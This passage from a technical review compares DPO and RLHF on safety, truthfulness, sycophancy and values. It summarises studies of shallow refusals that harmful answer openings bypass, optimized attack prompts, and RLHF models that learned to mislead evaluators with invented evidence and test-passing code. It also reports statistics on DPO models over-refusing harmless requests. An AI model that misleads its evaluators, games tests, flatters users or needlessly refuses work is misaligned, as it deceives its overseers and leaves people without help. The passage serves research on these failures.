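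The gradient of the DPO loss shows how this happens. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, which is the direction in which the network's parameters would have to move to make that answer more likely. Let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected answer. A training step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

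$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$$

The first term is the effect of raising the preferred answer's log-probability, and the second is the side effect of lowering the rejected answer's. If the two answers are similar, their gradients tend to point the same way, so lowering one log-probability also lowers the other. When $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, the preferred answer becomes less likely. The gap between the two log-probabilities still widens, because it changes in proportion to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which cannot be negative.

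A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose it can answer only "Never", "No" or "Yes", and training can adjust only one number, $h$. Each word has a position on a scale of agreement: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". Raising $h$ by some amount adds that amount times the word's position to the word's score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. Now train it to prefer "No" to "Never" with $\beta = 0.1$:

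| | Never | No | Yes | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.693 |
| After $h$ rises by 1 | 1.4% | 69.9% | 28.7% | 0.644 |
| After $h$ rises by 2 | 0.2% | 24.7% | 75.1% | 0.598 |

The loss falls at every step, yet the model ends up answering "Yes" three times out of four. The model can favour "No" over "Never" only by moving up the scale, and "Yes" lies further up. At the start, the gradient is −0.05 for "No" and −1.05 for "Never". Their product, 0.0525, is larger than the square of the first, 0.0025, so the probability of "No" falls immediately.

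Displacement also occurs in real models. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on three models using a single prompt, which asked for a one-word answer on whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to conflicts between many training examples, long answers or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, because displacement occurred here with one prompt and one-word answers, and the team saw similar results without SFT.

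Displacement can also be harmless, because its effect on safety depends on where the lost probability goes. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained probability were other ways of writing "yes".

Training a model to prefer one refusal to another can make refusals in general less likely, because refusals resemble one another. A developer will collect many such pairs by sampling two answers to each unsafe prompt from a model that already refuses most of them. Pairing a refusal with a harmful answer should be much safer. This fits the SafeRLHF results, where DPO was safest when every pair combined a safe answer with an unsafe one.

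Razin and colleagues propose to find the risky pairs in advance with a centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. As a network reads an answer, it computes a vector, called a hidden embedding, before each token. If $H_w$ is the sum of these vectors for the preferred answer and $H_l$ is the sum for the rejected one, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score is the gradient expression with its sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients, so a high score means the preferred answer may lose probability. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals. This worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss function to reward the model directly for the preferred answer. Other similarity measures, including word overlap between the two answers, were worse at identifying the harmful pairs.

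PPO and iterative DPO should be less prone to this problem, since a competent reward model would give low scores to any harmful answers they sampled. That may help explain iterative DPO's 99.9% safety rate on SafeRLHF. The lower risk is a prediction, however, because Razin and colleagues analyzed only DPO and related losses.

### When safety depends on the opening words

A model can pass ordinary safety tests yet still be easy to push into harmful behaviour. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trace much of this fragility to the first few words of an answer. They gave models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

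Most of the safety effect comes from the opening words of a refusal. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, because text that opens with an apology rarely continues with instructions for a crime. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin. Qi and colleagues also compared the chat models with their untuned versions token by token on harmful answers, and found that they differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

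This kind of safety often fails when an answer starts in a harmful direction. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers under normal conditions, but it gave them 42.1% of the time after five tokens in a harmful direction and 57.0% of the time after 40.

This weakness also appears with RLHF, which Meta and Google used to train the chat models in the study. Qi and colleagues explain that the reward in RLHF depends on answers the model writes itself. This on-policy sampling helps in many other experiments, but here it hides the problem. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training has no chance to correct what would follow. If the model opened harmfully once in 10,000 answers, one pass through all 31,000 of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning prompts would have produced about three such openings, even if every prompt had been harmful.

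The mathematics of RLHF gives a second reason. If $p$ is the opening of an answer and $c$ is a possible continuation, the ideal RLHF model continues with probability

$$\pi^*(c \mid x, p) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c \mid x, p)\, e^{r(x,\,pc)/\beta}$$

If every continuation of a harmful opening earns the same low reward, the exponential factor cancels, and after that opening the ideal model behaves exactly like the reference model. It turns back more often only if the reward model gives higher scores to answers that turn back. For example, if the reference model turns back once in 1,000 times and doing so earns 0.5 more reward, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal model turns back about 13% of the time. Ideal DPO has the same solution and therefore the same weakness.

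The DPO loss does not determine where in an answer the probability changes, because it depends only on the total log-probability. One model could lower the log-probability of a 100-token harmful answer by 10 at the first token alone, and another could lower it by 0.1 at every token, with the same loss. But if the first token were generated anyway, the first model would continue as before, while the second would be about 20,000 times less likely than before to write the rest of that answer.

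Better data can fix much of this. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 safety examples, many of which start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve its other behaviour. The harmful response rates fell sharply:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
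| Optimized attack prompts, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized attack prompts, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's win rate on a chat benchmark dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. This extra stage was a form of SFT, so developers could add it after either RLHF or DPO. People and models rarely write answers that reverse course in this way, so the ordinary preference data used by both methods is unlikely to contain such examples.

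The same weakness makes safety easy to lose in later training, even on harmless data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues, its harmful response rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they kept the first five tokens of each answer close to the original model's predictions, the rate reached only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

### Later attempts to improve DPO's safety

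These 2024 results are from models that are now old. Later work has tried to control which parts of an answer DPO changes, sometimes by giving the opening more influence. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that the opening of an answer matters most for its quality but has too little influence on the DPO loss.

A DPO preference pair might have a 40-token refusal and a 400-token harmful answer. If training lowers the log-probability of each of the last 360 harmful tokens by only 0.03 and changes nothing else, the margin grows by 1.08 at $\beta = 0.1$ and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.29, even though the model is no less likely to begin the harmful answer.

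Their method, prefix-oriented equal-length training (POET), cuts both answers to the length of the shorter one and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The team trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from the same project as SafeRLHF, and tested them on 500 harmful instructions. The classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave safe answers 45.2% of the time with DPO and 82.1% with POET. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the rate rose from 78.3% to 87.3%.

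The Mistral result shows that a poor safety score for DPO may come simply from the relative lengths of the two answers in each preference pair, but it does not show that the model became hard to manipulate. POET concentrates training on the early part of an answer, where Qi and colleagues found that safety behavior was already too concentrated. Xiao and colleagues' safety test did not include attacks that get past the opening of an answer, harmless requests, or models trained with RLHF.

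*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how far into an answer DPO suppresses unsafe tokens. It compares standard DPO with a staged version on three models, using 200 rejected answers from a test set similar to the training data. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 under standard DPO and 9.0 under the staged version. Standard DPO therefore had some effect deep in the answer and taught more than a polite opening. Suppression over the whole answer also roughly tripled with staged training, which seems to have strengthened the effect throughout rather than only moving it deeper. The staged models were also better at resisting attacks on the opening of the answer.

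### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on most of these tests. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, measured both how models respond to harmful requests and whether they refuse harmless ones. They tested eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They first trained each model on Alpaca, then used safety labels from PKU-SafeRLHF to build preference pairs. They compared DPO with three related methods, including their own, Suan. The table averages their results over the eight models. The harmful requests come from four test sets, while OR-Bench, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that look harmful.

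| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench | Answer quality, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

DPO cut harmful answers by about 85%, so its effect went well beyond tone. But it also made the models refuse almost a third of the harmless requests on OR-Bench. For example, a Mistral model trained with DPO refused to explain how to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching.

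SafeDPO, a 2025 variant of DPO, automates part of the filtering that Xu and colleagues did by hand. It discards pairs of two unsafe answers, reverses a pair if the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and requires a larger margin when only one answer is safe. Its low rate of harmful answers is partly misleading, because some of the models had become worse at answering anything. Gemma-2 scored 2.1 for answer quality after SafeDPO training, compared with 2.8 before any fine-tuning.

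Suan aims at likelihood displacement. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\right) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \log\cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\tau$ controls how early the first term stops pushing the answers apart. The second term penalizes any change in the probability of either answer, up or down. In the worked example for the DPO loss, log-probability changes of +2 and −3 gave the same loss as changes of −2 and −7. In Suan, the sum in the second term is about 1.3 in the first case and 3.2 in the second, so training favours the outcome in which the preferred answer gains probability.

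On average, Suan answered nearly twice as many harmful requests as DPO, although Cherednichenko and Klypa describe its safety as superior. Suan did strike a better balance between safety and needless refusal, but the comparison favours it because they chose its settings using three of the benchmarks in the final evaluation and left the other methods at their published defaults. When they varied $\beta$ on Llama-3.1, however, Suan still refused fewer harmless requests and gave more helpful answers than DPO at every value. They did not test resistance to jailbreaks or any reinforcement learning methods, so their results cannot show whether PPO would have struck a better balance on the same data.

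They link DPO's needless refusals to its drift away from the reference model. As evidence, they show that the probability of preferred answers fell during DPO on Gemma-2, an effect called displacement. Yet of the eight DPO models, Gemma-2 refused the fewest harmless requests on both tests. Displacement therefore looks like an incomplete explanation, although it may have been greater in the other models.

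A simpler explanation is that if the preference pairs only reward caution, a model has little reason to learn when caution is unnecessary. Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Safe at the Margins*. They call DPO's role in safety training "underexplored", especially for languages with little training data. They trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B for Southeast Asian languages, to avoid toxic replies in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore.

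The preference pairs covered only unsafe prompts, and the preferred answer was always a refusal. Each harmless prompt had a single good answer, which standard DPO cannot use, so the experiments also included Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a related method that learns from individual answers marked as good or bad.

| Training | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
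| Before training | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO without SFT | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| SFT, then KTO on all prompts | 99.6% | 1.0% |

When trained on the same unsafe prompts, KTO models refused even more harmless requests than DPO models did. Adding harmless prompts to the KTO data almost eliminated the problem, so the lack of such examples is a more likely cause than the DPO loss. A developer could add them to DPO data by pairing a preferred helpful answer to a harmless prompt with a needless refusal, but Lim and colleagues did not try this. RLHF would probably need such examples too, since a reward model trained only on comparisons in which the refusal was preferred could learn to score any refusal highly.

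SFT produced most of the safety improvement in this experiment, and it also made needless refusals less common after DPO. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) also found that DPO did better after SFT, in a model with only 350 million parameters. DPO alone lowered the share of harmless answers from 42% to 36%, while SFT followed by DPO raised it to 44%. These results are very weak evidence because, with only 50 test prompts, the changes amount to three answers and one answer.

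Lim and colleagues' toxicity scores are less informative than their refusal rates. They claim a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the measured rate for their best model fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. After SFT and DPO, the automatic measures classified 99.4% of the answers to unsafe prompts as refusals and 8.1% as toxic, so at least 7.5% were classified as both. Some of these were probably refusals wrongly classified as toxic. All the trained models had toxicity scores between 5% and 10%, which are too close together to show which method was safest, given errors of that size.

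## Experiments on truthfulness, sycophancy and values

Preference training, including DPO, can change which claims a model makes and which side it takes on a moral question. When researchers trained models with PPO and DPO on the same pairs of opposing opinions, DPO usually changed the models' stances far more, although its higher learning rate may explain part of the difference. Much of the evidence on factual accuracy and sycophancy comes from experiments with only one of the two methods, so it is less useful for comparing them.

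Truthfulness, sycophancy and values need separate tests. A model that says the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon has the fact right. If it then agrees with a user who insists that astronauts have seen the wall from there, it is being sycophantic, which means giving way to a user's mistaken view. Whether governments should pay to send people to the Moon is a question of values that no fact can settle.

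### Training for factual accuracy

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used DPO to make 7-billion-parameter Llama models write more accurate biographies and medical answers. Without using human labels, they sampled several answers to each prompt, scored each one for truthfulness, and made a preference pair from every two answers with different scores. Ten biographies of each of 296 people yield up to 13,320 pairs, and six answers to each of 900 medical questions yield up to 13,500.

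The score has two versions. In the first, GPT-3.5 splits an answer into separate claims, and a smaller model checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. In the second, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a Llama model answers it 20 times without using an outside source. If the most common answer comes up 15 times, the claim scores 0.75.

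This second score depends on how consistently the model answers the question, not on whether the claim matches the answer it usually gives. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" and "Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute" lead to the same question, so they should get about the same score. A model could learn from such scores which subjects it knows well enough to write about, but not which claim about a subject is right.

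The Wikipedia labels worked better, producing the only models in the comparison that made more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones on both tasks. Both counts matter because the score is the proportion of claims that are correct, so a model could raise it by saying less. A biography with four true claims and no false ones scores 1, while one with 18 true claims and two false ones scores 0.9. Models trained on the consistency score narrowly failed to improve both counts.

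These gains probably reflect more than a change of tone. The test covered 59 people and 50 medical conditions that did not appear in the training data, so the models are unlikely to have learned new facts about them from the pairs. More likely, they made better use of information they already contained. For example, a model might give someone's birthplace correctly 40% of the time and otherwise name one of many other cities. Its most common answer is then right, even though most of its answers are wrong. DPO can make that answer more frequent without adding any knowledge, which would also explain why Ivison and colleagues saw almost no change on a knowledge exam. However, the same kind of Wikipedia check produced both the training labels and the final scores, so the models may have learned some of the checker's mistakes.

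The paper also reports a factual error rate 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers than that of Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained with RLHF. But Meta used general human preferences, while Tian and colleagues used labels for factual accuracy on the tested tasks. The result shows that targeted labels help, but comparing DPO with PPO would require giving PPO the same truthfulness score as its reward. RLHF can also reduce made-up information, as it did for InstructGPT in 2022.

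More recent work applies the same idea to summaries. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) builds DPO pairs from several automatic measures, none of which is fully reliable. A summary is factually consistent if it agrees with its source text, even if the source is false. The paper gives simplicity and efficiency as its reasons for using DPO instead of reinforcement learning, but these don't show which method makes summaries more accurate. The direct comparison by Ivison and colleagues, in which DPO had a small average lead on truthfulness, is still better evidence on that question.

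### Convincing errors

People in a hurry often miss plausible-sounding errors that an automatic fact-checker can catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

In the reading task, a model based on Llama-2-7B received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The team trained the models with PPO.

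For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they imitated human judgment without a learned reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the reward went to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
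|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more often correct, but people approved of them more. With the first reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than guessing. The reading model learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. Some of these changes are in presentation, but inventing evidence is a failure of truthfulness.

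Wen and colleagues did not train a model with DPO, so their experiment cannot show that RLHF is worse than DPO in this respect. If labelers prefer a convincing wrong answer, DPO will learn from the same mistake. The problem may still be worse with PPO, because it can find misleading arguments that no labeler has seen, while offline DPO learns mainly from those already in its dataset. Iterative DPO with the same flawed reward model would probably carry a similar risk.

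### Sycophancy

Misleading an evaluator is different from giving way to a user, but both can have the same cause. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic. Even a slight bias of this kind in the labels could have a large effect. Suppose labelers choose the answer that agrees with a mistaken user 55% of the time, and the SFT model agrees with such users in 20% of its answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, both ideal RLHF and ideal DPO would again multiply the odds of agreement by about 7.4, raising the rate from 20% to 65%.

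A developer could try to reduce sycophancy by training on pairs in which the user is wrong, the preferred answer corrects them, and the rejected answer agrees. The data would also need pairs in which the user is right. Otherwise the model could learn to contradict every user, just as models trained on safety data without harmless prompts learned to refuse too much.

A good test of sycophancy should present each question without a user opinion, then with a wrong one, and then with a correct one. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly on its own but only 60% after the user suggests a wrong answer, sycophancy has lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points. An ordinary truthfulness benchmark would measure only the 80%.

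Preference pairs can be used to train a model to flatter users. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used DPO followed by SFT to train three models to adopt various personas, including one that always agrees with users, praises them heavily and excuses their mistakes. They checked whether this persona's replies sounded in character, but not how often it abandoned a correct answer under pressure. They also didn't train any models with reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether DPO or RLHF makes sycophancy easier to teach or remove.

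### Where a model's stances come from

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) directly compares how DPO and RLHF affect values. The study measured models' opinions throughout SFT and preference training.

The study used 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty, drawn from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier project. A typical question is whether a country should stop immigration. At each checkpoint, the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o assigned each answer a probability of supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. If average support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45 during a stage of training, the drift is 15 points. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them. Gemini 2.5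 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

The team used Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion. For SFT, they compared WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, with Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. Both datasets quickly taught the models opinions, though neither was made for that purpose. SFT on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutrality on immigration by 38 points, and neutrality was near its peak after only 9% of the training steps. SFT on Alpaca barely changed the same model's neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 15 points.

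The opinions expressed in the datasets explain the difference. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral. Most of the neutral ones that the team examined more closely were refusals to take a side, which were common for GPT-3.5, the model that wrote the replies. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant examples supported the topic.

The team then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF with PPO, DPO and SimPO, the DPO variant without a reference model. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage caused little or no drift, and that DPO changed stances slightly more than the other methods. Their figures for UltraFeedback only partly support this. The table gives the change in support, neutrality and opposition, in points:

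| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5, −5, +1 | +7, −13, +6 | +11, −10, 0 |
| Immigration | +11, −10, 0 | +2, −12, +10 | +18, −17, −1 |
| Climate action | +20, −18, −1 | +1, −10, +10 | +27, −24, −3 |

DPO shifted the model most on abortion, but SimPO shifted it most on immigration and climate action. DPO had the smallest effect on climate action. A 27-point rise in support for climate action is more than a minimal change. All three methods made the model less neutral, but on immigration and climate action PPO and SimPO moved it towards support, while DPO moved it mostly towards opposition. All three used the same preference pairs, so the labels alone can't explain the difference.

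Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally modest drift to the preference pairs. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ mainly in length, tone or writing style. Training on such pairs will mostly change a model's style, which may be one source of DPO's reputation. A reward model trained on the same pairs would also have little besides style to learn from.

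### Preference pairs with opposing values

The team built a dataset of 9,453 prompts to test what the algorithms do when the pairs contain a real disagreement. A large Qwen model wrote two answers to each prompt, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was labeled as preferred in half of the experiments, and the opposing answer in the other half.

The next table shows how many points the models moved towards the preferred stance, averaged here over the 11 topics in the paper's detailed results.

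| Model after SFT | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | Support | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| Llama-3-3B, WildChat | Oppose | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | Support | −2 | +44 | +15 |
| Qwen-3-4B, WildChat | Oppose | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| Llama-3-3B, Alpaca | Support | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| Llama-3-3B, Alpaca | Oppose | +36 | +27 | +2 |

DPO changed more than tone. On abortion, the Llama model trained on WildChat was almost entirely neutral before DPO. It then moved 84 points towards support with one set of labels and 90 points towards opposition with the other. The test questions covered the same topics as the training prompts but were not the same questions.

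PPO hardly changed the stances of either model trained on WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values set by SFT, and they attribute this to its KL penalty. The last row of the table is a serious exception. PPO moved the Alpaca-trained model's stances towards opposition by 36 points on average and had a larger effect than DPO on eight of the 11 topics. The paper reports the same drift figures for Qwen-3-4B after Alpaca, to two decimals in every cell. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the evidence for the exception comes from only one model, and it is unclear which.

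The learning rates also make the methods hard to compare. The team took its settings from earlier work and used a rate 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO, the two methods that moved the WildChat models less. Equal rates would not have guaranteed a fair comparison, because a good rate for one algorithm can be bad for another. But since the team didn't test a range of rates for each method, we can't tell how much of DPO's larger effect comes from its loss function.

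The low learning rate cannot fully explain PPO's small effect, since PPO shifted the Alpaca model substantially at what appears to be the same setting. A shortage of supportive answers to reinforce cannot fully explain it either. On climate action, DPO with reversed labels cut the WildChat Llama model's support by 40 points, so at least 40% of its answers must have been supportive before that training. PPO had many supportive answers to reward, yet it raised support by only 5 points. The quality of the reward models might matter, but the drift figures aren't enough to determine whether it does.

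The paper's account of DPO is also doubtful in places. It says that DPO amplifies the SFT model's existing stances and only partly shifts it towards others, because the training signal is strongest when the preferred answer is already likely. In the DPO loss, however, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, whatever its probability under the reference model. The Llama model trained on WildChat moved slightly further on average towards opposition than towards support. The team also found that DPO changed stances more with a larger $\beta$. This is the reverse of $\beta$'s effect in the ideal solution, so these runs probably ended far from that solution.

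The broader finding that SFT sets many of a model's values seems sounder because it does not depend on comparing algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of Google's Gemini models by Engels and colleagues as evidence of a similar pattern in safety behaviour. The choice of SFT data may therefore affect a model's values more than the choice between PPO and DPO, unless the preference data contain clear differences in values.

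### Whose values the model learns

Value Drifts treats each stance as the developer's choice. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how people's disagreement about such questions affects training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings for toxicity and emotional awareness, and compared DPO with GRPO.

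DPO lowered the toxicity score by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. DPO raised emotional awareness by 0.084 and GRPO by 0.029. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies, and its judgments agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

DPO's apparent advantage over GRPO may come partly from how the ratings were converted into rewards. GRPO needs a reward for each new answer the model writes, but the participants had rated only a fixed set of replies. The two qualities also concern how a reply treats its reader, so they are closer to manner than the stances in Value Drifts are. The experiment is therefore better evidence that DPO can make replies less offensive than that it teaches moral positions well.

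The raters' identity mattered less than the algorithm or the treatment of disagreement. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. With DPO, keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, a majority vote lowered it by 0.158, and using only unanimous ratings lowered it by 0.039. Ali and colleagues take this to suggest that disagreement contains useful information. But the unanimous set was much smaller, since raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies. Their better evidence is that averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229. Averaging and majority voting both reduce several ratings to one label, so the number of labels cannot explain why averaging did better.

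*PLURAL* (2026), a dataset of values from many countries, allows a test on a larger scale. DPO on one country's data brought models closer to that country's values in both automated and human evaluations. But the trained models showed much less variety than the people in the dataset. SFT preserved more of this variation than DPO, but still only 30%.

The ideal solution that DPO and RLHF share suggests one reason. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 80% in another prefer the same side of a question, and that the starting model takes each side half the time. SFT on their opinions would train the model toward rates of 60% and 80%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal preference-trained model would take that side more than 98% of the time for both countries, and the 20-point difference would almost disappear. If the two majorities were on opposite sides, training would instead exaggerate the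 difference. Switching from DPO to RLHF therefore would not by itself make a model reflect a range of opinions.

The choice of target is also debatable. *PLURAL* uses national averages and warns that a culturally typical answer may be undesirable. For example, a model could match the target by reproducing a common prejudice, which would be a safety failure.

### Whether a trained character is a value or a tone

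Character training aims to give a model lasting traits, such as curiosity or concern for others, instead of opinions on particular topics. Maiya and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. For each of 11 personas, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements, such as one expressing a willingness to tease the user gently.

A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while following these statements, and its answers were used as the preferred ones. The rejected answers came from the model in training, which answered without seeing the statements. The team ran DPO on these pairs, with two extra loss terms to stabilize training and help the traits generalize. Each model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on these texts in a final round of SFT.

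The team used two tests to check whether the character lasted. In one, they added instructions such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer as its real self, and a classifier then tried to identify the persona from the reply. Models that were only given a persona in their instructions often reverted to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Trained models kept their character best on average, and DPO followed by SFT worked better than DPO alone.

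In the other test, the original model answered a question in its usual voice, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO alone therefore produced traits that usually persisted even when a conversation had started out of character, and SFT made them more durable. However, a classifier can recognize a poetic persona by its metaphors and a sarcastic one by its jokes. A tone can be as persistent as a value, so these tests can't distinguish the two.

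Maiya and colleagues describe the change as more in manner than in content. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the original Llama model refuses. The caring, sarcastic, casual and poetic versions also refuse, each in its own voice.

Their test of "revealed preferences" is also inconclusive. They told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and GLM 4.5 Air guessed from the reply which one the model had chosen. Training on a loving persona raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits from 0.44 to 0.87. But many of the traits are styles of interaction, such as pedantic or supportive. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the preferred answers used in training, so the measurement is somewhat circular.

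The clearest sign of a change in content comes from a persona that hides harmful advice behind apparent helpfulness. The team tested it on TruthfulQA by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers, so tone could not affect the scores. They fell by 12 points for Llama, 19 for Qwen and 8 for Gemma. Many of the preferred answers in the training data contained subtle errors, and the models evidently learned to favour false claims as well as a malicious style. The scores reflect DPO and SFT together, so DPO's share of the drop is unknown.

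Even benevolent personas may make a model less truthful. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 with the loving persona. These drops are several times the standard error, although the paper treats the changes from all but the malicious persona as minimal. Llama's score fell by 3 points with the flourishing persona and hardly changed with the loving one, while Gemma's rose slightly with both.

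A better test would remove differences in tone and check whether the choices still differ. For example, another model could rewrite every reply in the same neutral style before scoring, or the trained model could answer only by selecting an action. The test should also include cases where pleasing the user conflicts with protecting their welfare. Suppose a user is proud of a plan to stop taking a necessary medicine and asks for a one-word verdict. A model that had learned only a caring tone might approve, because approval sounds kind. A model that had learned to value the user's welfare would say no, and it would also put welfare first in situations that its training pairs did not cover.

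Bhatia and colleagues' stance scores meet part of this standard because they record which side an answer takes, whatever its style. But their questions ask for opinions directly, so the scores don't show whether a model's opinions affect what it does. For example, a model that argues against immigration might still give a migrant sound legal advice.

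## Measurements of what each method has learned

Some researchers test how well a model ranks answers, or trace what training changed inside the network, instead of scoring what the model writes. On unfamiliar data, DPO's implicit reward is somewhat less reliable than a separate reward model. But the language models that RLHF produces seem no better than DPO models at ranking answers by probability. The best-known study of DPO's internal effects did not include RLHF, so it can't show that DPO's changes are shallower than RLHF's.

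### How accurate the implicit reward is

The implicit reward that a DPO model assigns to an answer is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

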